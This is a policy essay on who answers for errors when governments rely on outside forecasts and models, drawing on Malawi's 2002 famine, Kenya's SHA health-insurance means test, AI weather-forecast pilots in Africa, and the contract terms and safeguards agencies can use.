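Malawi's 2002 famine happened long before AI forecasting, but data collectors, forecasters, lenders, donors and ministers all contributed to it. Floods in early 2001 cut the maize harvest by 32 per cent, from 2.5 to 1.7 million tonnes (Devereux, 2002). Stephen Devereux, of Britain's Institute of Development Studies, interviewed officials, donors, charities and traders for his report, *The Malawi Famine of 2002*, which the charity ActionAid commissioned.

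FEWS NET forecast a maize shortfall of 273,000 tonnes. But when it converted all food into its maize equivalent, using the agriculture ministry's estimate of a large cassava and potato harvest, it calculated a surplus of about 438,000 tonnes. Foods other than maize therefore changed the balance by some 711,000 tonnes, about two-fifths of the maize harvest.

The ministry overestimated root crops. Devereux attributes this to faulty methods, made worse by the ministry's efforts to show that its policy of moving farmers away from maize was succeeding. FEWS NET still reported a national surplus in January 2002, when Devereux says the deaths began. At least 300 to 500 people died by April, and civil society groups' lists suggest between 1,000 and 3,000.

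Better evidence had been available for months. In October 2001 Save the Children reported that maize prices in Mchinji district had risen by 340 per cent since January and that 40 per cent of households had run out of food. The government and donors rejected its call for action because official statistics showed no shortage. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The failure of early warning in Malawi in 2001*, an assessment by FEWS NET and other agencies in November reached essentially the opposite conclusion to Save the Children's.

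By then Malawi had also emptied its grain reserve. Donors had wanted an independent agency to run the reserve and cover its own costs, so the government gave the agency no capital, and the agency borrowed commercially to buy 167,000 tonnes of maize. By early 2001 the maize was almost two years old and the agency was deep in debt. The IMF advised it to export some of the grain and hold a much smaller reserve. The agency sold 35,000 tonnes to Kenya and Mozambique in April and May, while the ministry was still lowering its harvest forecasts. By August the reserve was almost empty.

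### Who blamed whom

Malawi's president, Bakili Muluzi, said the IMF had advised the government to sell the grain reserve and use the money to repay its debts, according to The Independent. The IMF's head of external relations wrote to the Irish Times that the claim was "entirely false" and that the IMF had neither advised Malawi to sell its grain nor made sales a condition of lending (Dawson (2002), in *IMF and Malawi Grain Reserves*).

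The IMF's staff in Malawi had given Devereux a different account a few months earlier, saying they had "strongly advised" the government to cut the reserve to between 30,000 and 60,000 tonnes, but not to sell it all. Both accounts support the IMF's denial that it told Malawi to empty the reserve. The broader denial is hard to reconcile with its staff's account, because the government could hardly have cut a reserve of 167,000 tonnes to 60,000 without selling grain.

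The staff admitted that they had relied on wrong crop figures, but argued that "the advice would have been correct if the information was correct". This is a weak defence for selling a grain reserve, because countries keep reserves partly in case their harvest forecasts are wrong. The smaller reserve of 60,000 tonnes that the IMF recommended would still have provided some protection. Malawi had no public food stocks for three months, and imports arrived at only 15,000 tonnes a month, so the reserve would have matched four months of deliveries.

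According to Global Policy Forum, the IMF's representative, Girma Begashaw, said the government had not even kept the 60,000 tonnes its own policy required and was "looking for someone to blame". The exports to Kenya and Mozambique came to only 13 per cent of the maize shortfall. Devereux could not establish what happened to another 60,000 tonnes. Interviewees alleged that politicians and business people had bought it cheaply and resold it after the price rose, but offered no proof.

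Donors blamed the government too. The agriculture minister had warned them in August 2001 of a large deficit, but they were sceptical. The surplus forecast gave them a reason to doubt the warning, and several were already in dispute with the government over corruption. When they learned that the reserve was empty, some demanded an explanation for the missing maize before they would send food. USAID said US rules barred emergency food aid to a country that had exported food in the same year, so the exports the IMF had recommended also delayed American help.

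Few of these parties had to answer to Malawians. The IMF explained itself to newspapers and researchers, but its founding treaty generally protects it from lawsuits in national courts. Formally, the policy was the Malawian government's. A government that wants an IMF loan describes its plans in a letter of intent, and the IMF's website labels the Government of Malawi's *Letter of Intent* (2002) "the property of Malawi". This arrangement respects a government's right to make its own policy, but it also lets a lender influence that policy without taking formal responsibility for it.

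Britain's aid did get a public examination. A parliamentary committee spent several months on an inquiry into the southern African crisis and visited the region, its chairman told the UK Parliament (2003). That committee is a forum in Bovens's sense, but British voters elect its members. The development secretary, Clare Short, told the UK Parliament (2003) that there were also inquiries into money missing from the grain sale, and that the story of IMF pressure was false.

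Malawi paid for much of the mistake. It borrowed $33 million from a South African bank to import maize, and in September 2002 the IMF (2002) approved a $23 million emergency loan.

### Kenya's health-insurance charges

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) uses a machine-learning model to set health-insurance charges for households without payslips. The model estimates a household's present means from 43 facts, such as its type of roof and whether it owns a radio. Although this is not a forecast, the case is relevant because consultants, a technology company, a donor-funded adviser and a ministry all contributed to the system, and critics warned of its main flaw before it launched in October 2024.

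*Hiding behind AI* (The Elephant, 2026) describes an investigation by Africa Uncensored and Lighthouse Reports with The Guardian. The reporters rebuilt the model from the national household survey that SHA had used to train it. According to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, the rebuilt model overestimated the spending of 80 per cent of the poorest households and underestimated that of more than 60 per cent of the richest.

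This pattern follows from how regression works. When indicators predict spending only moderately well, the model's estimates fall between a household's true spending and the average. Lighthouse Reports found that the rural model explained 46 per cent of the variation in spending, measured in logarithms. Suppose a typical household spends 40,000 shillings a month, and another household of the same size spends half as much. Its typical estimate would be:

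40,000 × 0.5^0.46 ≈ 29,000 shillings

SHA charges 2.75 per cent, so the household would pay about 800 shillings a month instead of 550. A household that spends 80,000 shillings would get an estimate of about 55,000 and pay 1,500 instead of 2,200. Better indicators would bring the exponent closer to 1 and shrink both errors.

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a USAID-funded consultancy, told reporters that the government had to choose which mistakes to reduce. It gave priority to assessing richer people correctly. Khaoya reasoned that a rich person who paid too little would never complain, while a poor person who paid too much could appeal. That made poor households responsible for finding the model's mistakes. One woman who appealed while pregnant was refused without explanation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer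 Health Costs* (2026).

Just before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight reported that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and would probably miscalculate their contributions unless SHA trained it on newer data. No such data existed, so IDinsight proposed adjustments that it expected to improve predictions for low-income households by 7 per cent. In tests by Lighthouse Reports, these changes reduced the share of households in the correct income band from 54 to 47 per cent. SHA therefore launched a system with a known flaw for which it had no proven correction. It could have postponed the launch or charged poor areas the minimum until it had better data, at some cost in revenue.

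When the reporters asked who was responsible, IDinsight said that it gave technical recommendations and that improving the model's overall performance was outside its contract. Its report left the changes to SHA and Safaricom, the telecoms company that leads the consortium supplying SHA's digital system. Neither told the reporters whether it had made the changes.

After the investigation appeared, SHA argued publicly that other countries use the same method and that the old flat fee took up to 5 per cent of an informal worker's income, as Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. SHA also said that 92 per cent of informal households had to pay 850 shillings a month or less, and that anyone who disagreed with a charge could ask for a review.

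SHA has a point about the old fee. A household earning 10,000 shillings paid 500, or 5 per cent, while the new minimum of 300 is only 3 per cent. But if the model estimates that household's income at 25,000 shillings, it will pay about 690, more than before. The 92 per cent figure does not show how often this happens, because it includes every household that should pay 300 and instead pays 800. To find out, SHA would need to compare its estimates with measured spending in a sample of homes. The reporters' figures are also limited, because they came from a reconstruction and survey answers, not real applications.

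### Disclaimers and contracts

Suppliers can use contracts to avoid paying for their errors. Standard open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, provide software "as is" and exclude liability as far as the law allows. This is reasonable for a free tool, but a ministry that runs a free model has to answer alone for the model's errors. Paid contracts often cap the supplier's liability. If a ministry pays $200,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most 2 per cent of a $10 million loss. It would also have to prove that the supplier broke the contract, which is difficult when the supplier promised only a probability.

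Kenya's contract for SHA's wider digital system gives the supplier other protections. The Auditor-General's report, in the State Department for Medical Services' *Annual Report and Financial Statements*, lists several clauses as unfavourable to the government. The consortium owns the system and all its intellectual property, except for infrastructure that will pass to the government. The government may not use its access to the system to build a competing one. Disputes go to arbitration under London rules, although the auditor argued that Kenya's procurement review board should hear them. Arbitration of this kind is usually confidential, so the public may never learn who was at fault.

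The consortium also planned to collect 2.5 per cent of members' contributions, plus fees on hospital claims and on tracking medical products. In the example above, it would earn 20 shillings a month from the poor household's charge of 800, and less than 14 from the correct charge of 550. The consortium therefore has little financial reason to look for overcharging, although a household that cannot afford the higher charge may pay nothing. There is no evidence that this incentive influenced the model.

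David Ndii, a government adviser, defended the deal, according to Nairobi Leo, saying that the state had spent nothing on the platform and that the 104 billion shillings in the contract were user fees over ten years. His defence answers the complaint about public spending, but patients and contributors still pay the fees and had no say in the contract.

### Auditors, parliaments and the right to information

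Kenya's audit office could examine the contract because a government department had signed it. It found that the department chose the supplier without competition and left the purchase out of its procurement plan. These findings are about the purchase, and an audit of this kind would not reveal whether a model overcharges the poor. The auditor cannot cancel a contract, and members of parliament have the final say on what follows from the report, according to The Standard's *Gathungu says MPs have final say on her SHA ownership report*.

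Journalists in Kenya used access-to-information law to obtain part of the model. The constitution gives citizens a right to information that the state holds, and to privately held information that they need to protect another right. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked SHA for its formula, variables and weights. SHA did not respond until the ombudsman ordered it to, and in November it disclosed the formula and variables but not the weights. The reporters could rebuild the model only because the national statistics office had also made the survey data available. A ministry's forecast would be harder to rebuild if the supplier had trained its model on private data.

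Another case against SHA shows the limits of the ombudsman's power. In November 2025, Saddam Amatonyo, a Kenyan citizen, asked SHA how much it and its predecessor had paid hospitals. SHA obtained a 30-day extension and then filed nothing. The ombudsman's ruling, *Saddam Amatonyo versus Social Health Authority* (Commission on Administrative Justice, 2026), came in July, more than seven months after the request. It gave SHA 21 days to comply, after which the ombudsman would recommend prosecuting its chief executive. With a delay that long, a farmer who needed to know how a ministry had forecast the rains would miss the planting season.

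Kenyan law allows a public body to withhold information if disclosure would substantially harm commercial interests, including intellectual property, or the government's ability to manage the economy. A supplier could use the first exemption to protect its model, and a finance ministry might use the second to withhold a growth forecast. The ombudsman ordered disclosure in Amatonyo's case partly because the request was for summaries rather than original records. By the same reasoning, a citizen would probably have a better chance of getting a table of past forecasts and outcomes than a model's code.

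Other countries' laws have similar limits. India's Right to Information Act of 2005 exempts trade secrets unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure. Malawi had no such law during the famine, and its Access to Information Act took effect only in 2020. These laws also help only people who know a forecast exists and have time to pursue it.

### Outside forecasts as a check on governments

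Outside forecasts can also make a government more answerable, because officials sometimes have reasons to hide hunger or a deficit. Malawi's president at first denied the food crisis and declared a disaster only on 27 February 2002. The government kept up its denial even during presidential visits to Europe and the United States, according to SARPN's *The Malawi Experience 2001-3*. An outside forecaster has no crop policy to defend, and if it publishes its figures, members of parliament can ask the government why its own differ. Chile's independent panels similarly make it harder for ministers to assume a high copper price.

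Malawi's experience gives this argument only partial support. FEWS NET was an outside forecaster, but it relied on the ministry's root-crop estimate and so made the official error more credible. The agriculture minister's warning to donors in August 2001 was closer to the truth than FEWS NET's forecast of a surplus. Charities and churches had independent evidence from villages, but officials and donors found it hard to believe, as Menon (2008) also recounts in *Famine in Malawi*. To correct a government, an outsider needs data that the government did not supply and a forum where officials and donors will consider them.

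It also needs the freedom to publish. IDinsight assessed the Kenyan model bluntly, but the public learned of the assessment only when reporters obtained a copy, about a year and a half after the launch. If parliament had seen it in September 2024, members could have questioned the minister before any household received a charge. FEWS NET normally publishes its forecasts, but its American funder can stop it from covering a country.

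A government can also use an outsider's model to avoid blame. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals in Kenya, called SHA's means test "a great tool for helping the government run away from responsibility". An outsider's estimate makes a minister more accountable only if the minister must still explain the decision to use it. In Kenya, the minister would have to explain why the government launched the model after its own consultants had warned that it would probably overcharge the poor.

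## Ways to use outside forecasts and keep control

A minister can answer for a decision based on an outside forecast only if the ministry can examine the forecast and manage without it. Some weather services now run an open model themselves with a foreign partner's help, or share one through a regional centre. An agency can also rent computers to run a model, or buy finished forecasts under a contract that lets it check the supplier's work and end the contract. In every case the agency will still rely on someone else, and under some of these arrangements it will spend more on staff time than on equipment.

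### Running an open model in Malawi

In April 2025 Malawi's weather service began a pilot with MET Norway, the Norwegian weather service, and ECMWF. The pilot uses Forecast-in-a-Box, software that fetches the starting conditions, runs an AI model and draws the maps. The model is a version of Norway's Bris adapted to Malawi, and Bris builds on ECMWF's AIFS. According to ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026), anyone can download the software and run open models on ECMWF's open data. Malawi could therefore keep producing forecasts if the partnership ended, as long as ECMWF kept publishing the data.

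The computer was a small part of the cost. The plan submitted to CREWS, a donor fund for early-warning systems, budgeted $250,000. CREWS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4All)* (2025) allots $150,000 of this to MET Norway, mostly for 1,751 hours of staff time, or about one person's working year. Malawi's share was $67,500, including $18,000 for equipment and $15,000 towards about four technical staff for six months. The remaining $32,500 was the WMO's administrative fee.

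The pilot team could not have finished in the time available without a partnership that began in 2019, according to MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025). Norway's aid agency funds that partnership, so the pilot's budget understates the full cost. A country without such a partner should expect to pay more and wait longer.

The two services planned to run AI and conventional forecasts side by side and score both. The Malawian service has run the AI system on its own premises since February 2026. *AI for EW4All in Malawi*, by the heads of the two services, Mtilatila and Skålin, reported that early results were comparable to those of ECMWF's models, and that the system forecast normal weather well but extremes less well. *Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box*, by Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues, examined a spell of heavy rain in December 2025. The model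 spread the rain over too wide an area, its winds may have been too light, and its temperatures were less accurate than the team had first thought.

Neither presentation includes error figures, and both call for more systematic evaluation. The pilot has therefore not yet shown that the AI forecasts are better than the conventional ones, especially for the storms that matter most. ECMWF also completely redesigned the software during 2026, so the team will need to evaluate the new version separately. Østvand, who manages the project, called the latest model "good enough for this pilot".

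Malawi runs the model once for each forecast, which gives a single rainfall figure and no probability. To apply the cost-loss rule, it would need many runs with slight variations. A 10-day forecast takes 19 minutes on an Apple desktop computer, so 50 runs would take nearly 16 hours, and the forecast would be out of date by then. A more specialised machine takes eight minutes per run, so it could complete ten in 80 minutes.

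Running a model is much cheaper than training one. Changing the inputs to Bris means retraining it completely, which takes 24,000 hours on a graphics processor, according to *Enhancing a high resolution data-driven weather prediction model with surface descriptors* (2026). At $1.50 an hour, the computing would cost $36,000, twice the pilot's equipment budget, and Malawi would need specialists to do the work. Malawi can run and judge the forecasts itself, and Lucy Mtilatila, who heads the Malawian service, says the collaboration means that "the capacity and knowledge remain with us". But the ability to retrain the model is still in Norway.

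SOFF is spending $3.8 million, about 15 times the AI pilot's budget, to repair four surface weather stations and install Malawi's first upper-air station in 15 years. The money was conditionally approved in June 2024, according to a Malawian presentation published by UNFCCC, the UN climate body. The government launched the five-year programme only in July 2026, according to UNDP's *Malawi launches SOFF Investment Phase to strengthen weather observations* (2026). Until those stations work, forecasters will have few measurements to check the AI model against. The AI work still depends on grants, and CREWS is paying to prepare a proposal for a second phase (CREWS, 2026).

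### Sharing a model in East Africa

A regional centre can spread the cost of specialists over several countries. ICPAC, a climate centre in Nairobi, works with the University of Oxford, the World Food Programme (WFP) and national weather services on AI rainfall forecasts. Their model, a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), corrects ECMWF's physical forecasts towards the rainfall that satellites later recorded. It learns by producing rain maps that a second network is trained to distinguish from real ones.

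*Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that corrects an existing forecast, which takes much less computing than simulating the whole atmosphere. The system can produce 1,000 possible rain maps for each of seven days in under half an hour on a standard desktop. Forecasters in Kenya and Ethiopia can therefore give a ministry the probabilities that Malawi's single run does not provide.

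Cooper and colleagues compared the forecasts with the historical average over a year from June 2023. Averaged over the region, ECMWF's uncorrected forecast of daily rainfall was worse than the historical average after two to three days. The corrected forecast was still better at seven days, the longest lead time they tested. In northern Somalia and the dry north, correction improved the forecast little or not at all. The team had seen some of that year's results before training its final models, which could make the scores too favourable. It therefore tested the forecasts on a second year that had not influenced any of the models. The second test cast doubt on some regional details, including the gains in western Ethiopia.

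The system underestimates the heaviest rain, above about 80 millimetres a day, by more than the uncorrected forecast does, so a flood agency would be unwise to rely on it alone. The team also trained and scored the model against the same satellite product, IMERG, which the team acknowledges has errors over swamps and in South Sudan. Uganda's digitised weather records, which date back to the 1940s, could support an independent check.

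A much simpler statistical correction did about as well on average, so a weather service worried about losing the AI system has a fallback that its own staff could learn to maintain.

In June 2024 ECMWF stopped providing one of the system's inputs, a measure of the energy available to storms. The team retrained the model with historical rainfall averages in its place and recovered about the same accuracy. Each version takes one to three days to train on a single GPU, hundreds of times less GPU time than Bris. However, Oxford researchers led this work, and it is unclear whether ICPAC or the national services could do it alone.

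Sharing also means compromise, because one version of the model did better over the Indian Ocean and another over Kenya. If ICPAC chose the version with the best regional average, Kenyans could get a worse forecast because that average includes rain over the ocean. National services should therefore score the model for their own territory and be free to run a different version.

Forecasters have used the system daily for three years, but mainly as extra guidance. Machio (2026) writes in *Can Artificial Intelligence Transform Climate Forecasting and Early Warning in Eastern Africa?* that the services are still testing it before full adoption. Staff have learned programming and forecast verification, and Kenya has spread these skills across its forecasting teams to avoid depending on a few specialists.

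Google's philanthropic arm and Denmark fund the work. The system can run on a desktop, but WFP's *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for Anticipatory Action* (2025) describes staff processing and reading forecasts online with donated cloud credits. The weather services should make sure they can also produce the forecasts on their own machines in case the credits stop.

### Renting computers in the cloud

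An agency without suitable computers can rent them. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (Ndlovu, 2026) describes a South African system built in February 2026 around Atlas, an open weather model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The system produces a 15-day global forecast every six hours and answers the public's questions through WhatsApp. Ndlovu puts the cost at $1,430 to $1,730 a month, including $1,088 for the rented GPU, with the rest going to servers and a database.

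An agency that runs a forecasting model on rented cloud computers doesn't need a supercomputer or a company that sells finished forecasts. It can keep the code, choose when to run the model and move to another cloud provider. But it has a monthly bill and relies on Amazon, Microsoft, the GPU company Lambda, WhatsApp's owner Meta and the US weather agency, which supplies the starting data. If the finance ministry doesn't release the money one month, the forecasts stop, whereas a desktop in Malawi would keep running. A year of cloud rental costs about $17,000 to $21,000, close to the $18,000 that Malawi's pilot budgeted for equipment.

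The agency could spend less by renting the GPU only when needed. If each of the four daily runs took 15 minutes, the agency would need the GPU for about 30 hours a month and pay $45 instead of $1,088. But a GPU might not be available during a storm, so it may be worth paying to keep one reserved.

The monthly figure leaves out staff and the cost of sending messages. Ndlovu assumes 8.4 million active users and quotes a fee of half a US cent per message, plus Meta's own charges. Sending one alert to all of them would cost at least $42,000, or about as much as two years of computing. A government that budgeted only for the computing could be unable to afford to send warnings in its first flood.

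Ndlovu reports no test of the forecasts against South African weather and relies on global benchmarks, which may hide poor results for local rainfall. The paper also finds the system at least 2,000 times cheaper than a radar network. But radar measures rain as it falls, and an agency needs measurements to check any model.

Before the floods of January 2026, South Africa's weather service issued an accurate warning at its highest level, but evacuations came late, so better forecasts may not have been the main need. WhatsApp messages might have helped people evacuate sooner, although they would not reach people without smartphones. A language model writes the WhatsApp replies, and one sample reply advises a traveller to postpone a trip, so the weather service would have to decide who checks such advice and who is responsible for it.

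### The three arrangements and the four tests

| Test | Malawi with Norway | East Africa with ICPAC and Oxford | Cloud design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Forecasters compare it with conventional forecasts, but have few stations and no published error figures | Two years of scores against satellite rainfall | Possible, because the system stores its forecasts, but no local scores yet |
| Contest | Forecasters send feedback to the developers, who adjust the model | Forecasters report problems, and retraining is cheap | The agency can change the software but would struggle to retrain the model |
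| Replace | Other models run in the same software | A simple statistical correction does about as well | The agency can move to another cloud provider or model |
| Answer | The national service answers for its warnings, and its partners mainly to their funders | The same | Whoever issues the forecasts |

All three make it fairly easy to replace the model, but each starts from data produced by either ECMWF or the US weather agency. A national service should test in advance whether its model also works with the other centre's data, so that it could switch within a day if its usual source stopped publishing.

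None of the arrangements gives a farmer or a ministry a claim against a foreign partner whose model fails. This is less serious than it was with Malawi's grain reserve in 2001, because the national service runs the model, sees its errors and decides what to publish, so people can fairly ask it to explain its warnings. An agency that receives only finished forecasts has to negotiate other ways to get answers before it signs an agreement.

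### Terms to put in a contract

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, says poorer governments can obtain AI by buying a finished product, hiring a company to build one, or encouraging companies to enter a market where no product exists. Its paper *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* explains why each approach needs different screening. A ministry buying a finished forecast can test it on past seasons. If it hires a company to build one, there is nothing to test yet, so it has to judge the company's people and previous work. If no company serves its crops or region, it could offer a prize for the best score on a shared test, much as researchers compared several models for India's monsoon.

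The think tank also asks whether governments could reduce lock-in by basing contracts on a benchmark and switching to whichever supplier scores best, or whether benchmarks change too quickly for this to work. The idea suits forecasting better than most uses of AI, because last year's rainfall will still be a fair test in ten years, provided no supplier has trained on it.

Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a non-profit that advises governments on procurement, recommends that buyers secure open interfaces, full access to their data and help with the transition to a new supplier. These terms apply to AI in general. For a forecast, an agency could ask for the following:

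| Term | What to ask for | Test it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast archive | A dated copy of every forecast, with its version number, on the agency's own computer | Check |
| Data export | The agency's records every month in a common format, with the codes and maps needed to read them | Replace |
| Notice of changes | Two months' warning, with past seasons redone using the new version | Check |
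| Test access | Forecasts for past seasons that the agency chooses, and permission to show the results to an auditor or university | Check, contest |
| Explanations | A written reply within a week when the agency questions a forecast | Contest, answer |
| Exit help | Several months of support at a price fixed in advance | Replace |

The agency should receive copies of the forecasts throughout the contract, not just at the end, because a bankrupt supplier may be unable to hand them over. The archive can be small. Ndlovu's global forecasts take up about 16 gigabytes a day, but the grid points over South Africa make up only about 0.2 per cent of that, or some 10 gigabytes a year.

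Suppliers will charge for such terms. The ministry in the earlier example paid $120,000 to convert its old records when it changed supplier. If monthly export adds $10,000 a year to a three-year contract, the export is worth buying when the chance of switching is above 25 per cent. Procurement guides also recommend shorter contracts, which give the agency more chances to leave but help only if it can afford to switch.

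Open Contracting Partnership also advises buyers to tie payments to tested results, but this can go wrong with forecasts if the contract rewards the wrong score. For example, a supplier that estimates the chance of drought at 30 per cent and earns a bonus for each correct yes-or-no forecast will do best by always forecasting no drought, which is right seven times in ten. The Brier score avoids this because stating the honest 30 per cent gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating zero gives 0.3.

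Even a good accuracy score is unreliable when it covers only a few forecasts. A ministry can sensibly pay for accuracy with weekly disease forecasts, but a yearly harvest forecast would give it only three scores in a three-year contract, so luck would decide much of the payment. For the harvest forecast, it should pay for things it can observe, such as on-time delivery and error messages when an input is missing.

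A small agency may lack both the lawyers to draft these terms and the bargaining power to get them. Many agencies buy AI tools without the expertise to assess the supplier's claims, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. Standard clauses reduce the work because one legal team writes them for all agencies. Australia has written model clauses for AI and put its guidance in the online marketplace where its agencies buy technology, so buyers see it when they need it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposes that US states adopt standard clauses and require fact sheets from suppliers.

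Poorer governments could adapt such clauses together, or ask donors to do it. When a donor pays for a forecast, it signs the contract and has the bargaining power, so the agency should ask it to include the archive and exit terms. Donors have reason to agree, since they'll want to know whether the forecasts they paid for were any good.

### Running the old and new systems together

The World Bank's Hallegatte recommends combining AI with existing models and forecasters' judgement. A small office then has to maintain and check two systems, but it can save much of that work by examining only the days on which they disagree. When both forecast heavy rain, or both forecast none, they are either both right or both wrong, so those days do not help to show which is better.

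Suppose the two systems disagree on 40 days in a rainy season, and the new system is right on 28 of them. If the systems were equally good, each would be right on about 20, and the new one would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being right on 28 or more. Staff only have to look up the rainfall for those 40 days, not the whole season. Neighbouring days often share the same weather, so the evidence is a little weaker than this. Seasonal forecasts disagree too rarely for the method to work quickly.

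A second system is a poor backup if the same event stops both. When Cyclone Jude struck southern Malawi in March 2025, a power shortage prevented the weather service from running its conventional model. An AI model in the same building would have lost power too, but a modest battery could keep it running, because a desktop drawing 300 watts for 19 minutes uses only about 0.1 kilowatt-hours. MET Norway could also run the model for Malawi on its own computers in two minutes and send the maps by phone. The two services should arrange and test this before the next cyclone.

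Publishing several forecasts can also confuse the public. Hallegatte warns that cheap AI has already multiplied competing forecasts and warnings in some countries and damaged trust in them. Mtilatila and Skålin also want regulations and standards to limit the number of sources. An agency can run multiple systems internally, but it should publish one official warning and record how it chose that warning.

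Agencies can find out whether their fallback works by rehearsing a month without the supplier. In a ministry that uses weekly dengue forecasts, one official could spend four weeks writing down which provinces should get mosquito control, using only case reports and the previous week's count. The ministry would still act on the normal forecasts, so the exercise would put nobody at risk. Afterwards, the ministry could compare the two sets of decisions and list whatever the official could not find, such as a password or a map.

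The ministry should choose a month in the dengue season, because in a quiet month almost any method gives the same answer. If the official's decisions are much the same without the forecast, the ministry knows it can manage without it for a while and may be paying too much for it. If they are much worse, the ministry knows what it would lose and can judge how much a backup is worth.

### When an unchecked forecast is better than none

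These safeguards take up scarce staff time. An office with two analysts has roughly 440 working days a year. If archiving takes three days, checking disagreements ten, the rehearsal eight and reviewing the contract four, the total is 25 days, or about 6 per cent of the office's capacity. The analysts could otherwise spend that time getting warnings to villages.

Delaying the use of AI forecasts also does harm. CREWS estimates that floods affect about 100,000 people in Malawi each year and droughts 1.5 million. A forecast would help only some of them, but a service that insisted on good local measurements before using AI would have made them wait years. Malawi began its AI pilot more than a year before it launched the programme to repair its stations. Richer governments also face delays. Open Contracting Partnership finds that cautious approval processes often slow even low-risk AI projects.

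The cost-loss rule can show when waiting is worse than acting. For example, a district office might receive flood alarms it cannot check. Floods occur in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. The alarms are right 30 per cent of the time if the forecast is good, and 5 per cent of the time, by chance, if it is worthless. The office can move supplies uphill for $1,000 or hire boats and crews for $2,500, and either would prevent a $10,000 loss if a flood came.

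| | Moving supplies | Hiring boats |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per alarm | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Average gain per alarm if the forecast is good | $2,000 | $500 |
| Average loss per alarm if the forecast is worthless | $500 | $2,000 |
| Chance that the forecast is good needed to justify acting | 20% | 80% |

If the office sees at least a one-in-five chance that the forecast is good, it should move its supplies, even if it thinks the forecast is probably worthless. The forecast's scores in neighbouring countries may be enough to justify moving them. Hiring boats requires much more confidence, and usually local evidence. IGC similarly advises governments to begin with low-risk uses.

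The example works because the office adds a precaution it would not otherwise have taken. An unchecked forecast is more dangerous when officials use it to withhold help, as happened in Malawi in 2001. The government and donors would probably have done better that year with no national forecast. An agency should not cancel a precaution, sell a reserve or dismiss a field report because of a forecast it cannot check.

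That rule is harder to follow when supplies are limited, since sending more medicine to one district means sending less to another. The ministry then has to compare the forecast with its present method instead of with doing nothing. If the present method is a spreadsheet that leaves many clinics without medicine, as in Sierra Leone, an imperfect forecast could easily be better. Trying the forecast in a few districts first would limit the harm if it is worse.

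An office too busy for all the safeguards should at least keep its own record of forecasts and outcomes. This takes a few minutes a week and doesn't delay help to anyone, and the office can't do it properly afterwards if the supplier keeps no archive. The office should also set a date for reviewing the record, such as the end of the first rainy season for daily forecasts. If the forecast has done no better than the old method by then, the office should stop using it, as IGC advises for any AI project with weak gains. With a seasonal forecast, the office should keep to cheap precautions until someone has tested the model on past seasons.
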